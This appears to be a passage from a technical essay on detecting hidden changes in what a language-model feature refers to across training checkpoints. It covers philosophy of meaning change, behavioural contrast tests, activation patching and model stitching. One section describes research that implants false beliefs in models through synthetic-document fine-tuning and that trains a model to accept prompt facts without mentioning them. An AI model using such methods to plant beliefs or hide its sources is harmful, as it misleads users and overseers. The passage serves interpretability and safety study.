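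H. P. Grice and P. F. Strawson replied that these are still different ways of giving up a sentence. If "bachelor" came to mean a sociable man, people would stop accepting "all bachelors are unmarried", but that wouldn't make the sentence doubtful in its old sense. Quine could then ask how to tell the two ways apart. Chalmers (2011), in *Revisability and Conceptual Change in "Two Dogmas of Empiricism"*, proposes an answer based on Rudolf Carnap's idea that we can learn what someone means by a word if we ask them to apply it to described cases.

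In one of his examples, Fred claims that all bachelors are untidy. Fred then hears about a tidy unmarried man of 25 and answers that bachelors have to be over 30. If Fred would have said the same about such a man beforehand, Fred simply had an unusual concept all along. If not, Fred's concept has changed. Chalmers also puts this in terms of probability:

P₂(S) = P₁(S | E)

P₁(S | E) is the probability Fred initially gives sentence S on the supposition that evidence E is true. P₂(S) is the probability he gives S after learning only E. If Fred reasons perfectly and S keeps its meaning, the two should be equal. So if they differ even though Fred reasoned perfectly, the meaning of S has changed.

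To test the "alive" feature this way, we would give A a passage about the ventilated patient that also explains what B has learned about brain death. If A's reading falls from 6.8 to about 0.9, B's answer was already implicit in A, which suggests that B corrected a mistake. If it stays at 6.8, that suggests the feature's meaning changed.

The test has several weaknesses. Heck asks which language we should use to describe the cases, and what happens if a description is misleading or the speaker makes a mistake. A may not have learned enough about the brain to understand the explanation. Chalmers admits that the words in the descriptions may themselves change meaning, and that his account depends on ideal reasoning. Training adjusts weights to predict text better, not to reason ideally, so B might depart from A's earlier answer because training overwrote something useful.

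Topey (2018) also defends Quine. In *Quinean holism, analyticity, and diachronic rational norms*, he argues that Quine's argument needs only a modest form of holism and that a principled criterion for meaning change is hard to find. *Quinean Updates* concludes that Chalmers's criticisms do not undermine Quine's argument.

Even if Quine is right that there is no sharp boundary between a change of meaning and a change of belief, some changes could still clearly be one or the other. His doubt is most damaging to a role theorist, for whom "B corrected a mistake" and "B means something else" may describe the same change. A causal theorist can hold that history fixes reference, and so doesn't need to divide A's links into meanings and beliefs first.

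### Values attached to the feature

The choice between the verdicts matters in practice if an agent's goal is defined in terms of the feature. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) considers an agent that replaces the world model in which its programmers specified its goal. For example, the programmers might define a temperature goal in terms of the movements of atoms, and the agent might then adopt a quantum model with no clearly defined atoms. The agent then faces an ontological crisis, because its goal may have no definite meaning in the new model.

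De Blanc's tentative solution is a map φ from states of the new model to states of the old one. The agent values a new state s at U(φ(s)), the value its old goal U gives to the translated state. If the translation is uncertain, φ gives a probability for each old state, and the agent averages their values, weighted by those probabilities. An algorithm looks for a pair of translations, one in each direction, that let each model reproduce the other's predictions about the results of actions and what the agent will observe.

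In a small test, an agent believed it was in a corridor with four positions and wanted to stand at the right-hand end. It could see only whether it was at the left end, the right end or neither. It then learned there were five positions. The best map the algorithm found matched the new ends with the old ends and divided the new middle position almost equally between the two old inner ones. So the agent's goal was still to stand at the right-hand end, as we would hope.

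Suppose an agent with A's world model gives each living person a value of 1 and each dead person a value of 0. When it adopts B's model, the runner and the body in the mortuary are as easy to translate as the ends of the corridor. The hospital patients are harder. A map based on heartbeat gives 1 to the brain-dead patient on a ventilator and 0 to the surgical patient on bypass, so the agent might protect the first at the expense of the second. A map based on brain function reverses these values, and an even split gives both patients 0.5. De Blanc's method chooses a map by the structure and predictions of the two models, not by which patients the programmers wanted to protect.

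A related problem can arise before any model changes. Wentworth observes in *The Pointers Problem* that people mostly value things they infer rather than observe directly. For example, they want other people to be happy, not just to look happy. But some things in a person's world model may not exist. If someone cares about the happiness of ghosts, an AI system that tries to help has to work out what in the real world, if anything, that value concerns. The system may make false predictions if it uses the person's model, but the value may no longer be defined if it uses a better one.

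Wentworth is more optimistic about trees, because they form a repeating pattern that even an alien with a very different world model could recognise. Being alive is more like being a tree than being a ghost, since nearly all cases fit a clear pattern. The pattern is unclear only in cases like those in the hospital.

A designer could match A's feature with B's to find where to attach the old goal in the new model, but the match would not show that the goal still concerned the same people. If A's feature meant heartbeat and B's meant brain function, the goal would concern different people even though the feature's label and top examples stayed the same. Contributors to the forum LessWrong similarly warn that changes in an AI system's ontology could go undetected until something goes wrong.

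### The argument from gradual training

One could argue that training is too gradual for reference to change unnoticed. Each step alters the weights only slightly, so neighbouring checkpoints match closely, and a change that small can't alter what a feature refers to. If the feature refers to the same thing in each checkpoint as in the one before, it must refer to the same thing in the last checkpoint as in the first.

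A feature can match closely between neighbouring checkpoints and still match poorly between the first and last. A cosine of 0.97 corresponds to an angle of about 14 degrees. If a feature's direction turned by this much between every two neighbouring checkpoints, always the same way in the same plane, after six comparisons it would be 84 degrees from its original direction, with a cosine of about 0.10. If each turn were at right angles to all the earlier directions, the cosine after n comparisons would be 0.97ⁿ, which takes 76 comparisons to fall below 0.10. Raising the threshold to 0.999 would only delay the problem, since with turns in a single plane the cosine would still fall below 0.10 after 33 comparisons.

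A changed direction needn't affect a feature's responses, because the surrounding layers can adjust to it. But the responses can also change gradually. The reading for the ventilated patient could fall from 6.8 to 0.9 in 59 steps of 0.1, while the bypass patient's reading rose from 1.1 to 6.3 in steps of less than 0.09. A researcher who allowed for a little noise would accept each step. Kitcher describes a similar process for scientific terms. New ways of fixing a term's reference can replace the old ones a few at a time until none remain, even though each stage overlaps with the next.

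The claim that a small change can't alter reference is doubtful. If possible referents lie very close together, every small change may shift the reference a little. If they are far apart, most small changes make no difference, but one eventually can. Norton illustrates this with a bag of coins that weigh about 5 grams each. At 51 or 52 grams we would still say there are ten coins, but by 55 grams we would say eleven. If the weight rises a tenth of a gram at a time, one of those increases has to change our answer.

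A causal-chain theorist may still hold that reference stays the same throughout training because the history is unbroken. But one large update would preserve that history as well as a thousand small ones, and the example of Madagascar shows that an unbroken history isn't always enough to preserve reference. Researchers can catch a gradual change in the readings if they compare each checkpoint with the first one as well as with its neighbour, and include passages in which heartbeat and brain function don't stop together.

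## Behavioural tests for hidden semantic drift

A behavioural test runs both checkpoints on the same passages and records how strongly the feature activates and what each checkpoint answers. Choosing the passages takes most of the effort. The results can show where the two checkpoints respond differently, which matters on every theory that gives a feature's role some part in fixing its reference. They can't settle what the feature refers to without a theory of reference.

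### Building cases that separate the rivals

The researcher first lists the properties that the feature could stand for, given its strongest examples. For the "alive" feature, these might include having a beating heart, being capable of consciousness, being legally alive and being described as alive. The runner and the teacher have all four. For each pair of properties, the researcher then writes a passage where one applies and the other doesn't. The brain-dead patient on a ventilator separates heartbeat from consciousness, and the missing sailor whom a court has declared dead separates both from legal status. To isolate being described as alive, a passage could quote a newspaper that lists someone among the survivors of a shipwreck, then mention that divers had already found the person's body.

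A contrast passage usually differs from ordinary ones in other ways besides the intended one. If B's reading is low for the ventilated patient, the feature might be responding to the word "ventilator". A passage about a paralysed but fully conscious patient on the same machine would test this.

Even harmless changes of wording can affect which latents are active. In *Beyond a Bag of Features*, Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026) put up to five adjectives in front of a noun and recorded which latents were active on the noun itself. Some of the noun's latents became inactive, even though a yellow shovel is still a shovel. *When Language Models Fall in Love* (2023) reports that a single verb can be enough for a model to treat an inanimate object as animate, and suggests that psychological verbs are especially strong cues. A passage in which the brain-dead patient "waits" for visitors would therefore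 be a poor test. Using several wordings of each case, some with irrelevant details added, gives an estimate of how much the reading varies with wording alone.

Crossing two properties makes it possible to measure the effect of each. The runner, the bypass patient, the ventilated patient and the body in the mortuary cover all four combinations of heartbeat and capacity for consciousness. The effect of heartbeat is the average change in the reading when only the heartbeat changes, which at A is ((9.6 − 1.1) + (6.8 − 0.0))/2 = 7.65. The other effects follow in the same way:

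| Checkpoint | Effect of heartbeat | Effect of capacity for consciousness |
|---|---|---|
| A | 7.65 | 1.95 |
| B | 2.15 | 7.55 |

### How many examples a sample needs

Suppose a researcher reads random passages that activate the feature, hoping to come across one on which the rivals differ. If such passages make up a fraction p of the total, the chance of finding at least one among n is

P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

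If p = 0.005, twenty passages have about a 9.5 per cent chance (1 − 0.995²⁰) of including at least one that is disputed. To raise that chance to 95 per cent, the researcher has to read 598 passages, since ln 0.05 / ln 0.995 is 597.6. If only one passage in 100,000 is disputed, the number rises to about 300,000.

The twenty strongest examples do worse than twenty random ones because they come from the undisputed core, where every rival applies. A ventilated patient with a reading of 6.8, for example, won't appear in a list that includes only readings above 9. This core also may not contain the cases that people find most typical. Bolik and colleagues compared the latents active for a category, such as "bird", with those active for its members, and found that the overlap was essentially unrelated to how typical people judged each member to be. They measured sets of latents rather than the strength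 of a single one, so the result is only suggestive here.

Sampling at every level of activation improves the odds of finding a disputed passage. Suppose 100,000 passages activate the feature and 500 of them are disputed, including 400 of the 4,000 with activations between 6 and 7. One passage in ten is disputed in that band, so twenty passages from it give an 88 per cent chance of finding at least one. The researcher doesn't know in advance which band to search, but could take twenty passages from each of ten bands. Those 200 passages give at least an 88 per cent chance, compared with 63 per cent for 200 random ones. The researcher should use activations at both checkpoints to set the bands, since the bypass patient passage has an activation of only 1.1 at A but 6.3 at B. The passages should also come from several corpora because, as the BERT study showed, a pattern that appears in one corpus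 may be absent from another.

If the researcher has listed the right rivals, every contrast case written to separate them is disputed, so p is 1 and a single passage is enough to find the difference. The researcher can then use twenty versions to measure its size. But contrast cases don't show how much ordinary text the change affects, so they can't replace the random sample.

### Comparing the checkpoints

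A researcher can take separate readings at the two checkpoints using an SAE trained on A and then frozen. Chopra argues that any difference in the latents' activity then reflects a change in the model, since the SAE has not adapted. But the difference could also arise because an SAE can work less well on activations unlike those it was trained on. The researcher should therefore also check how far each activation extends along the feature's direction, and repeat the test with retrained SAEs.

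Retraining an SAE on A from a different random start provides a baseline. If the matching latents in A's two SAEs already differ by 4 on the ventilated patient, a difference of 5.9 between A and B is weak evidence of change. Random directions provide a second baseline, because training on hospital text may have moved the activations for all hospital passages, which would also shift readings along many arbitrary directions. The researcher can calculate the two effects in the table along a thousand random directions, scale each direction by its normal variation, and see whether the "alive" feature stands out. Kassem and colleagues cite research in which fine-tuning mostly altered the higher layers, so it makes sense to test more than one layer.

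A test should also record the model's answers, because they can differ from what its features track. *The Grounding Gap* (2026) asked 21 language models to list properties of abstract concepts. The models mentioned fewer internal states, such as feelings, than people did, and more verbal associations. Yet in two Gemma 3 models, the study found SAE latents that tracked concept categories missing from the models' free answers.

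### Deference tests

People who can't tell an elm from a beech still defer to those who can. To look for similar deference in a model, we can tell it that its usual marker doesn't match the underlying kind in a particular case. As in Chalmers's test, A reads an explanation of brain death along with the case of the ventilated patient, but now the passage adds that neurologists count such patients as dead. We record both A's answer and the feature's reading. If the reading drops and A answers that the patient is dead, A was apparently treating heartbeat as evidence of life and could be corrected. If only the answer changes, A may have reached it by a route that doesn't involve the feature.

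However, the word "dead" alone might lower the reading. One control passage could give the same explanation but add that the patient in question is conscious. Another could attribute the claim to astrologers instead of neurologists. If the reading falls just as far with astrologers, the model is responding to the latest assertion regardless of its source.

Human answers to such questions are less tidy than Putnam's argument suggests. Tobia, Newman and Knobe, in *Water is and is not H2O*, recruited 600 people online and gave each a story about water, gold or tigers on Twin Earth. In one version, the thing looked and behaved like the familiar kind but had a different underlying structure. Participants could say that it belonged to the kind, that it didn't, or that it did in one sense but ultimately, in another sense, did not. These are the answers to that version from those who passed the comprehension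 checks:

| Kind | Belongs | Does not belong | In one sense yes, in another no |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold | 6% | 26% | 68% |
| Tiger | 21% | 37% | 42% |
| Water | 21% | 25% | 54% |

When the thing also looked different, between 69 and 81 per cent said it didn't belong. A yes-or-no test would hide the most common human answer to the Twin Earth cases. Tobia and colleagues also expect context to affect which sense people use. A chemist who asks for a sample of water has composition in mind, while a parent who tells a child not to play in the water does not. The context must therefore stay the same when checkpoints are compared.

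Studies of language models' judgments about kinds have mostly used older models. *You are what you're for* (Zhang, She and colleagues) tested GPT-3 and BLOOM with stories about scientists who tried to turn one thing into another, such as a chicken into a worm. The stories varied the result's appearance (whether it looked like a chicken) and its purpose (whether it produced eggs or decomposed organic matter). A change of purpose raised the probability that GPT-3 would call the result a new thing by 0.80, against 0.11 for a change of appearance. In another experiment, a change in what the thing was made of had an effect of 0.46. When the stories varied all three, purpose mattered much more than composition for artefacts and living things, but only slightly more for things like lightning and soil. BLOOM's results were weaker and more mixed.

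Word association may explain part of the effect, because GPT-3 had supplied the purposes itself and so had already linked eggs with "chicken". But the design is easy to apply to checkpoints. It varies each property independently and measures which one the answers depend on.

Hu, van Paridon and Lupyan (2026), in *Failures and Successes to Learn a Core Conceptual Distinction*, tested whether language models distinguish properties that things have because of their kind from properties that are merely common among them. On a scale from −3 to 3, people gave "airplanes have wings" an average rating of 2.9, and 2.6 when the sentence began "Because they are airplanes". For the statement about passengers, the average fell from 1.8 to 0.6. Across 208 such statements, GPT-4's ratings distinguished the two types of property even after the researchers controlled for how common each property was, while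 GPT-3.5's barely did. Six older models failed, but the researchers tested those by comparing embeddings instead of asking questions, which may partly explain the difference.

One could ask A and B to rate the claim that people have a beating heart *because* they are alive. If B rated it much lower than A, but still gave a high rating to the claim that living people generally have a heartbeat, B would seem to treat a heartbeat as a common sign of life and no longer as part of being alive. This would only be evidence about the model's answers, so the feature would need its own test.

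A model's opinions about philosophy can't replace these tests. In an informal forum post, *How different LLMs answered PhilPapers 2020 survey*, one model endorsed externalism and cited Twin Earth. It could have learned that answer from philosophy texts without deferring to anyone in its own use of "water". That is also a reason to write new test cases instead of reusing famous ones. A model's answers to the tests can be useful even if they don't match people's. *Philosophical Significance of Artificial Intuitions* describes research in which nobody expects a model's responses to predict human ones, and a drift test can work the same way because it compares a model with an earlier version of itself.

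### Experiments that implant beliefs

To calibrate a test for drift, researchers need models whose beliefs have changed in a known way. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) produced such models by synthetic document fine-tuning. For each of 24 false claims, they described a world in which it was true, generated 40,000 documents set in that world, and trained Llama 3.3 70B on these documents, mixed with an equal number of web pages. The claims ranged from plausible news to an inverse cube law of gravity. The researchers then tested whether the model used the claim in related tasks and defended it when challenged. For example, a model taught that cakes bake at 450 °F instead of 350 °F had to write code for a smart oven.

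Most of the implanted beliefs passed, but those that contradicted basic knowledge were fragile. The model trained on the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, yet called it false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. A feature could be just as sensitive to context, responding to heartbeat in one type of passage and to brain function in another. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) adds that a model may only be playing a role, and that finding out whether training has implanted a belief is about as hard as finding out what any model believes.

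Slocum and colleagues also implanted 20 false facts and 20 true ones in a smaller model. Linear probes of its activations could distinguish most of the false facts from true statements, but not the most plausible ones. Drift experiments should also implant true facts as a control, because they help separate the effects of a false belief from those of training on synthetic documents.

These experiments also expose a problem with deference tests and Chalmers's test. A's reading may stay at 6.8 after the explanation because A doesn't accept the explanation, not because the feature's meaning has changed. Slocum and colleagues found that models given a false fact only in a prompt often abandoned it under pressure.

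Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, trained Qwen3-8B to accept whatever fact appears in a marked part of its prompt. They fine-tuned it on documents about thousands of false facts, placing the relevant fact before each document. On simple questions about facts not used in training, the original model acted on the fact without mentioning the prompt only 9 per cent of the time. This rose to 65 per cent after training on 100 facts and 86 per cent after 10,000. They also translated the middle-layer activations of both models into words. For a false fact, the original model's activations yielded many more words such as "false" and "wrong" than the trained model's did.

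With such a model, a researcher could state the facts about brain death in the prompt and compare the "alive" feature's readings with and without them. Both runs would use the same weights, so the researcher would not need to match latents. However, the model abandoned these beliefs more easily when challenged than beliefs from ordinary synthetic document training. Sutradhar and Roger also tried further training that rewarded the model for not mentioning the prompt, and they warn that this makes their behavioural measure harder to trust.

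No published study appears to have matched a feature before and after an implanted change of belief and then tested it on cases that separate rival referents. *MoRFI* (2026), which studies fine-tuning on new facts, comes fairly close. It identifies latents whose activity rises or falls steadily across checkpoints, but a steady fall could reflect learning, drift or neither.

A direct experiment could train three copies of A on different documents. The first copy would train on reports of the discovery of brain death, and the second on ordinary hospital documents in which the signs of life are always present or absent together. The third would train on documents in which people agree to use "alive" for anyone whose death has not been registered. If a test couldn't tell the features of the first copy, which learned a fact, from those of the third, which saw people deliberately change how they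 use a word, it would have little chance of distinguishing learning from drift in an ordinary training run.

### False alarms and misses

The swap in the hospital readings would count as a positive result on almost any behavioural test, even if B has only corrected A's mistake. Deference tests help by showing whether A would have changed its response if it had been given more information, though that won't satisfy a strict role theorist.

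False alarms become a bigger problem when researchers screen many features. Suppose 10 out of 1,000 matched features have changed their reference, and a test detects 95 per cent of these but also flags 5 per cent of the rest. It will flag about 59 features, of which only 9 or 10 will have changed. A flagged feature therefore needs a second test with new passages.

Misses are harder to estimate. The sampling calculation applies to passages that a person has to read, but a computer can take readings at both checkpoints on millions of passages and sort them by the difference. This will find a changed response if the corpus contains the right passage. It won't find cases that nobody has written about, and before the invention of the ventilator few people would have thought to describe a body with a beating heart and a dead brain. Trying every combination of properties soon becomes impractical,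 since ten yes-or-no properties give 1,024 combinations. A search based on readings alone would also fail to find the case of the missing sailor, because the feature's readings are the same at both checkpoints. Asking the model what officials will do next might reveal the change in how it uses the feature, and intervening on the feature's activations could test that use more directly.

If two models respond identically to every possible input, no behavioural test can separate them. *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?* (2024) applies the Twin Earth argument to two physically identical thinkers that deal only in language, and states no obvious reason why it should not also apply to language models, if they can refer at all. Mandelkern and Linzen point out that a speaker on Earth or Twin Earth can truly say there is no water on the other planet. Two identical models asked whether the other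 planet has water would also give the same answer, and both could be right, although they would be talking about different liquids.

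## Causal tests for hidden semantic drift

In the missing sailor's case, checkpoint B uses the "alive" feature differently from A, although the readings are the same. To detect such a change, a researcher has to alter the feature's activity inside each network and see what happens to the output.

Similarity scores can also fail to reflect what a network does with its activity. In *Representation biases*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025) describe a small network that perfectly learned two yes-or-no classifications, one easy and one hard. In the layer just before the output, the easy one accounted for over 50 per cent of the variance and the hard one for about 5 per cent. Representational similarity analysis (RSA) therefore rated the network as very similar to networks that had learned only the easy classification, and very different from those that had learned only the hard one.

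### Ablation, steering and interchange interventions

Ablation removes a feature's contribution to an activation. Steering adds a chosen amount of the feature's direction. An interchange intervention, also called activation patching, runs the network on a target passage but gives the feature the value it has on a different, source passage. For a direction v of length 1, the new activation is:

h_new = h_target + (v·h_source − v·h_target) v

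Suppose v is (0.6, 0.8). The target passage, about a patient on a ventilator, has the activation (2, 1), and the source passage, about a runner, has (6, 3). The readings along v are 2 for the target and 6 for the source. Suppose also that the later layers score words about tomorrow's plans by adding the first coordinate to half the second.

| Intervention on the patient's passage | Activation | Reading along v | Score for words about plans |
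|---|---|---|---|
| None | (2, 1) | 2 | 2.5 |
| Ablation | (0.8, −0.6) | 0 | 0.5 |
| Steering by 3 | (3.8, 3.4) | 5 | 5.5 |
| Interchange with the runner | (4.4, 4.2) | 6 | 6.5 |

The drop to 0.5 after ablation shows that the score depended on the feature for this passage. An unchanged score would have been weaker evidence, because other parts of a network sometimes take over when a researcher disables one. Steering shows that the later layers can respond to the direction, but the researcher may have used a strength that the network never produces. An interchange uses a value that the feature does take, so it tests whether the feature carries the difference between two passages. The runner's own score is 7.5, so the interchange closes four-fifths of the gap between the passages, and the rest lies outside the feature.

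All three interventions test what a feature's activity causes. They don't test what makes the feature active, which is the other half of its role. To compare two checkpoints, a researcher can repeat the same intervention in each or move activity from one into the other.

### Stitching two networks together

Model stitching passes a whole layer's activity from the early layers of one network, the sender, to the later layers of another, the receiver. The researcher freezes both networks and trains only a simple connecting layer. If the combined network is at least as accurate as the receiver alone, the two networks count as compatible, which many researchers have taken to mean that they capture similar information.

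Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025), in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, tested that inference on networks they had trained to use different information. Their first test used images of handwritten digits in which each digit always had its own background colour. One network had learned to recognise digits whatever the colour, and another to recognise colours whatever the digit. They could stitch the colour network into the digit network at every layer they tried, and the combination was more accurate than the digit network alone. But these images contained both cues, so some information about shape might have passed through the colour network.

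To rule this out, they removed the digits from the input. The new sender had been trained only on plain patches of ten colours, and the receiver on greyscale digits. They assigned a digit's label to each colour, then trained and tested the connecting layer on colour patches. The receiver scored 99.0 per cent on its own digits, and the stitched network scored 100 per cent on the colour patches at every layer.

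In the next experiment, Smith and colleagues made ten random vectors, one for each class, instead of using a sender, and added noise to produce 6,000 variations of each. They could stitch this clustered noise into the digit classifier too, and they also tried it on a classifier trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. There, accuracy was below 5 per cent at the two earliest joins but at least 96 per cent at all the later ones, compared with the classifier's own 76 per cent on photographs.

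They also stitched an ImageNet network to one trained to recognise ten birds by their songs. The combination, with the ImageNet network as sender, scored 88.4 per cent on ten categories of photographs, while the bird-song network had scored 78.0 per cent on its own task. This worked only when the networks were joined immediately before the final classification step, and earlier joins scored between 15.4 and 75.6 per cent. The result is less surprising than the one with colour patches, because the connecting layer and the final classification step together amount to a new linear classifier trained on the ImageNet network's activations.

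Smith and colleagues think stitching succeeded largely because the activations were well clustered, and accuracy did fall when they spread the noise more widely. A small example shows why clusters are enough. Suppose the sender represents red as (1, 0) and green as (0, 1), and the receiver answers "zero" near (3, 1) and "one" near (1, 4). The connecting layer can then be:

(x, y) → (3x + y, x + 4y)

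It sends red to (3, 1) and green to (1, 4), so the receiver answers "zero" to red and "one" to green. The layer (x, y) → (x + 3y, 4x + y) is just as simple and reverses the pairing. With ten classes, if none of the sender's class averages is a weighted sum of the others, a linear layer can send them to any ten points. It can therefore pair ten colours with ten digits in any of the 3,628,800 possible ways, with the pairing determined by the training labels. Smith and colleagues also stitched a digit network to itself with the labels shifted by one, so that it called a 7 an "8". This worked, especially in the later layers.

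To exclude leaks, Smith and colleagues departed from normal practice and tested the receiver on tasks it had never learned, using colour patches and noise. One could object that these tests were unfair, but their first experiment followed normal practice and still couldn't distinguish a network that used colour from one that used shape.

Balogh and Jelasity (2024), in *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity*, also found that a connecting layer trained only to get the right answers tends to produce activations unlike any that the receiver produces itself. They tested whether each layer of a network came out as most similar to itself. It did in only 64 per cent of cases for one architecture and 24 per cent for another. When they instead fitted the connecting layer to reproduce the receiver's own activations, every layer passed.

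### Testing what the sender ignores

That change doesn't solve the problem with colours and digits. Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2026), in *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*, found that networks relying on different cues still looked similar in their deeper layers under every standard way of training the connecting layer. They argue that ordinary stitching fails because it takes no account of what the sender ignores. Their method has four steps:

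1. Record the sender's activation, at the join, for a training image.
2. Start from random noise and adjust it until it gives nearly the same activation. The sender can now hardly tell the two images apart.
3. Train the connecting layer on such images, using the receiver's own responses to them as the targets.
4. Test the stitched network on ordinary images.

If both networks ignore the same things, the receiver responds to an adjusted image much as it does to the original, and what the connecting layer learns carries over to ordinary images. If the sender registers only colour, any image of the right colour is acceptable. A receiver that responds to shapes finds none in such an image, so its responses give the connecting layer nothing useful to learn. The method needs the receiver's responses as targets. When the researchers used the correct labels instead, it was as easy to fool as ordinary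 stitching.

Athanasiadis and colleagues stitched four senders into one receiver, a classifier of small photographs. The senders were the receiver itself, a copy trained from a different random start, a network trained by a different method, and a network that relied on a coloured pixel planted to reveal the category. With the new method, agreement with the receiver fell more sharply for each sender in that order, and for the pixel network it soon dropped to chance. They point out that nobody has an independent standard of functional similarity to check the method against, and they tested only image classifiers.

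This method would be harder to use on a language model because researchers can't adjust text smoothly, as they can an image. They would have to search for different passages that A represents almost identically. If A hardly distinguished a brain-dead patient on a ventilator from a sleeping patient on one, but B did distinguish them, the method could expose the difference.

### Model Alignment Search

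Stitching replaces the receiver's entire activation. Grant (2025), in *Model Alignment Search*, transplants only the part that affects behaviour, and requires the transplant to work in both directions. Take a target activation h₁ in model 1 and a source activation h₂ in model 2. Each model has its own learned rotation, Q₁ or Q₂, which may also rescale the activation. The matrix D keeps the first few coordinates and sets the rest to zero, and I is the identity matrix, which leaves everything unchanged. The transplant is:

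h₁_new = Q₁⁻¹[(I − D)Q₁h₁ + DQ₂h₂]

The procedure runs as follows:

1. Run each model on a different sequence and record an activation from each.
2. Rotate both activations so that the information that affects behaviour falls in the first few coordinates.
3. Replace those coordinates in model 1's activation with model 2's, and keep the rest.
4. Rotate the result back and let model 1 continue from there.
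5. Compare its output with what it ought to produce if the transplanted information were its own.

Training adjusts only the rotations, using transplants in both directions between models and within each model. The within-model transplants help keep the rotations from carrying irrelevant activity across. The final score is the accuracy on new transplants in the direction that works worst.

Grant tested the method on small networks that handle quantities. In the basic task, a network sees between 1 and 20 objects and then must respond that many times. If it has seen three objects and receives the count from a network that has seen seven, it should respond seven times. Other networks had to give the remainder after dividing the number by four, or the number rounded to the nearest multiple of three. All the networks were more than 99.99 per cent accurate.

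Within each of these networks, Grant could find coordinates that behaved like a single number. But transplants between networks trained on different tasks worked less well than one would expect if the networks encoded that number in the same way. One possible reason is that the remainder network stored only remainders. Three objects and seven would then leave it in the same state, and no rotation could recover which number it had been shown. Grant's results don't establish this explanation, but they do show that "number of objects" can be a reasonable label in two networks whose encodings aren't interchangeable.

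The method also revealed a difference between two architectures trained on the basic task. Recurrent networks, which carry a state from one step to the next, kept a running count. Transformers, the architecture behind current language models, recomputed the count at each step, so they had no running count that changing one step's activation could reset. The two architectures looked more alike under RSA and centred kernel alignment (CKA) than under the transplants. Stitching between recurrent networks worked almost perfectly even with a connecting layer limited to two dimensions, while Model Alignment Search needed at least four. Stitching is easier because it can use any activity in the sender and needs only one workable activation for each answer.

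In a larger experiment, Grant fine-tuned several copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter language model on either toxic or nontoxic text. Transplants between two toxic models predicted the source model's words more accurately than transplants between a toxic and a nontoxic one. The nontoxic models showed no significant difference of this kind. This is evidence that fine-tuning changed how the models use some of their activity. But the transplant covered everything relevant to behaviour at once, so we can't tell from it which features changed. Grant also warns that the rotations may not remove all irrelevant activity.

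### Can a patch create the mechanism it seems to find?

Model Alignment Search extends distributed alignment search, which learns directions within a single network such that patching along them has the expected effect on the output. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) argue in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that such a search can find a direction the network doesn't normally use.

The simplest example is a network that copies its input x. It has three internal units with the values (x, 0, x), and its output is twice the second unit plus the third. The first unit varies with the input but has no effect on the output. The second could affect the output but is always zero, so the third alone determines the output.

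Suppose the input is 1 and we patch in activity from a run with input 5. Patching the third unit gives (1, 0, 5) and the correct output, 5. Patching along the direction that combines the first two units equally gives (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1, which is also 5. The difference between the two runs in the first unit has activated the second unit, and the result looks exactly as if the patch had transplanted the input's value.

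Makelov and colleagues report a real case in GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI language model. The model reads that Mary and John went shopping and that John gave some milk to someone, but the sentence stops before the recipient's name. The right continuation is "Mary", and the model partly relies on which name came first to find it. The researchers found a direction that seemed to carry the order of the names in a block of one layer that earlier work had found to contribute little to this task. Patching this direction reduced the model's log-odds in favour of the right name by 46.7 per cent, although patching the whole block slightly increased them. When the researchers removed the part of the direction that can't affect the output, the reduction was only 13.5 per cent. A direction in the residual stream, which carries information between layers, did much better. Patching it made the model choose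 the wrong name 74.8 per cent of the time, and 63.1 per cent of the time after the same removal.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that this test would also reject good directions. In the copying network, the third unit's direction is (0, 0, 1). Removing the part that can't affect the output leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2), and patching along this vector without rescaling it gives 1.8 instead of 5. But the patching formula assumes a vector of length 1. With the vector rescaled to that length, the output is 5 and the third unit passes. The suspect direction then passes too, because a network with only one output has only one direction left after the removal. So the test can't separate the two directions in this network, although the reason differs from the one Wu and colleagues give. Makelov and colleagues themselves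 call the distinction artificial in the copying network, because rotating its units would swap the directions' roles.

Wu and colleagues also question the real case. The patch that reduced the log-odds by 46.7 per cent changed the model's answer only 4.2 per cent of the time, which they regard as a failure to find anything. They point out that a fall in the right name's probability from 0.505 to 0.5025 would also reduce the log-odds by about 50 per cent. Makelov and colleagues had argued that a consistent shift of that size matters because several components often share a task, and three of them together could change the answer. Wu and colleagues also reject the word "illusion" and regard such directions as simply facts about the geometry of the network.

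Both groups place the information about name order in the residual stream, and both found that patching the suspect block rarely changes the answer. To study drift, researchers need to know whether a pathway operates when nobody intervenes, and a successful patch doesn't establish that.

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, show that the problem is more general. Three common methods, including distributed alignment search, produced activations outside the network's natural range. Suppose all natural activations lie within a distance r of a centre at (0, 0). Combining the first coordinate of (r, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, r) gives (r, r), which is about 1.41r from the centre. This may be harmless if the difference doesn't affect later layers. It may also activate a pathway that the network never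 normally uses, which could produce the expected output for the wrong reason. Grant, Han and colleagues were able to reduce the problem by adding a training term that keeps patched activations close to natural ones.

A control can help distinguish a real effect from disruption. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) patched activations that affect a model's stated confidence. The patch recovered 24.3 per cent of the confidence at one token and −1.4 per cent at the next, although the activations were about equally unusual at both. Disruption alone would probably have affected both tokens.

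### How much a successful transplant proves

The result of a transplant also depends on which maps between networks the researcher allows. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under reasonable assumptions, a sufficiently complicated map can make any network appear to carry out any algorithm. A successful transplant is therefore informative only if the map is restricted, and most researchers restrict it to linear functions. This restriction relies on the hypothesis that networks encode concepts as directions. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports that no exception is known in a pretrained large language model, though small recurrent networks can encode information in clearly non-linear ways.

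Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, set out what each kind of evidence supports. If steering along a direction reliably makes a model refuse requests, the direction can control refusal, but the model may not use it when it refuses without steering. If patching a component changes the output, the component is sufficient for that change under the conditions tested, but it may not be necessary, and other components might have the same effect. They reviewed 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers and judged that about half could be read as stronger than the methods supported.

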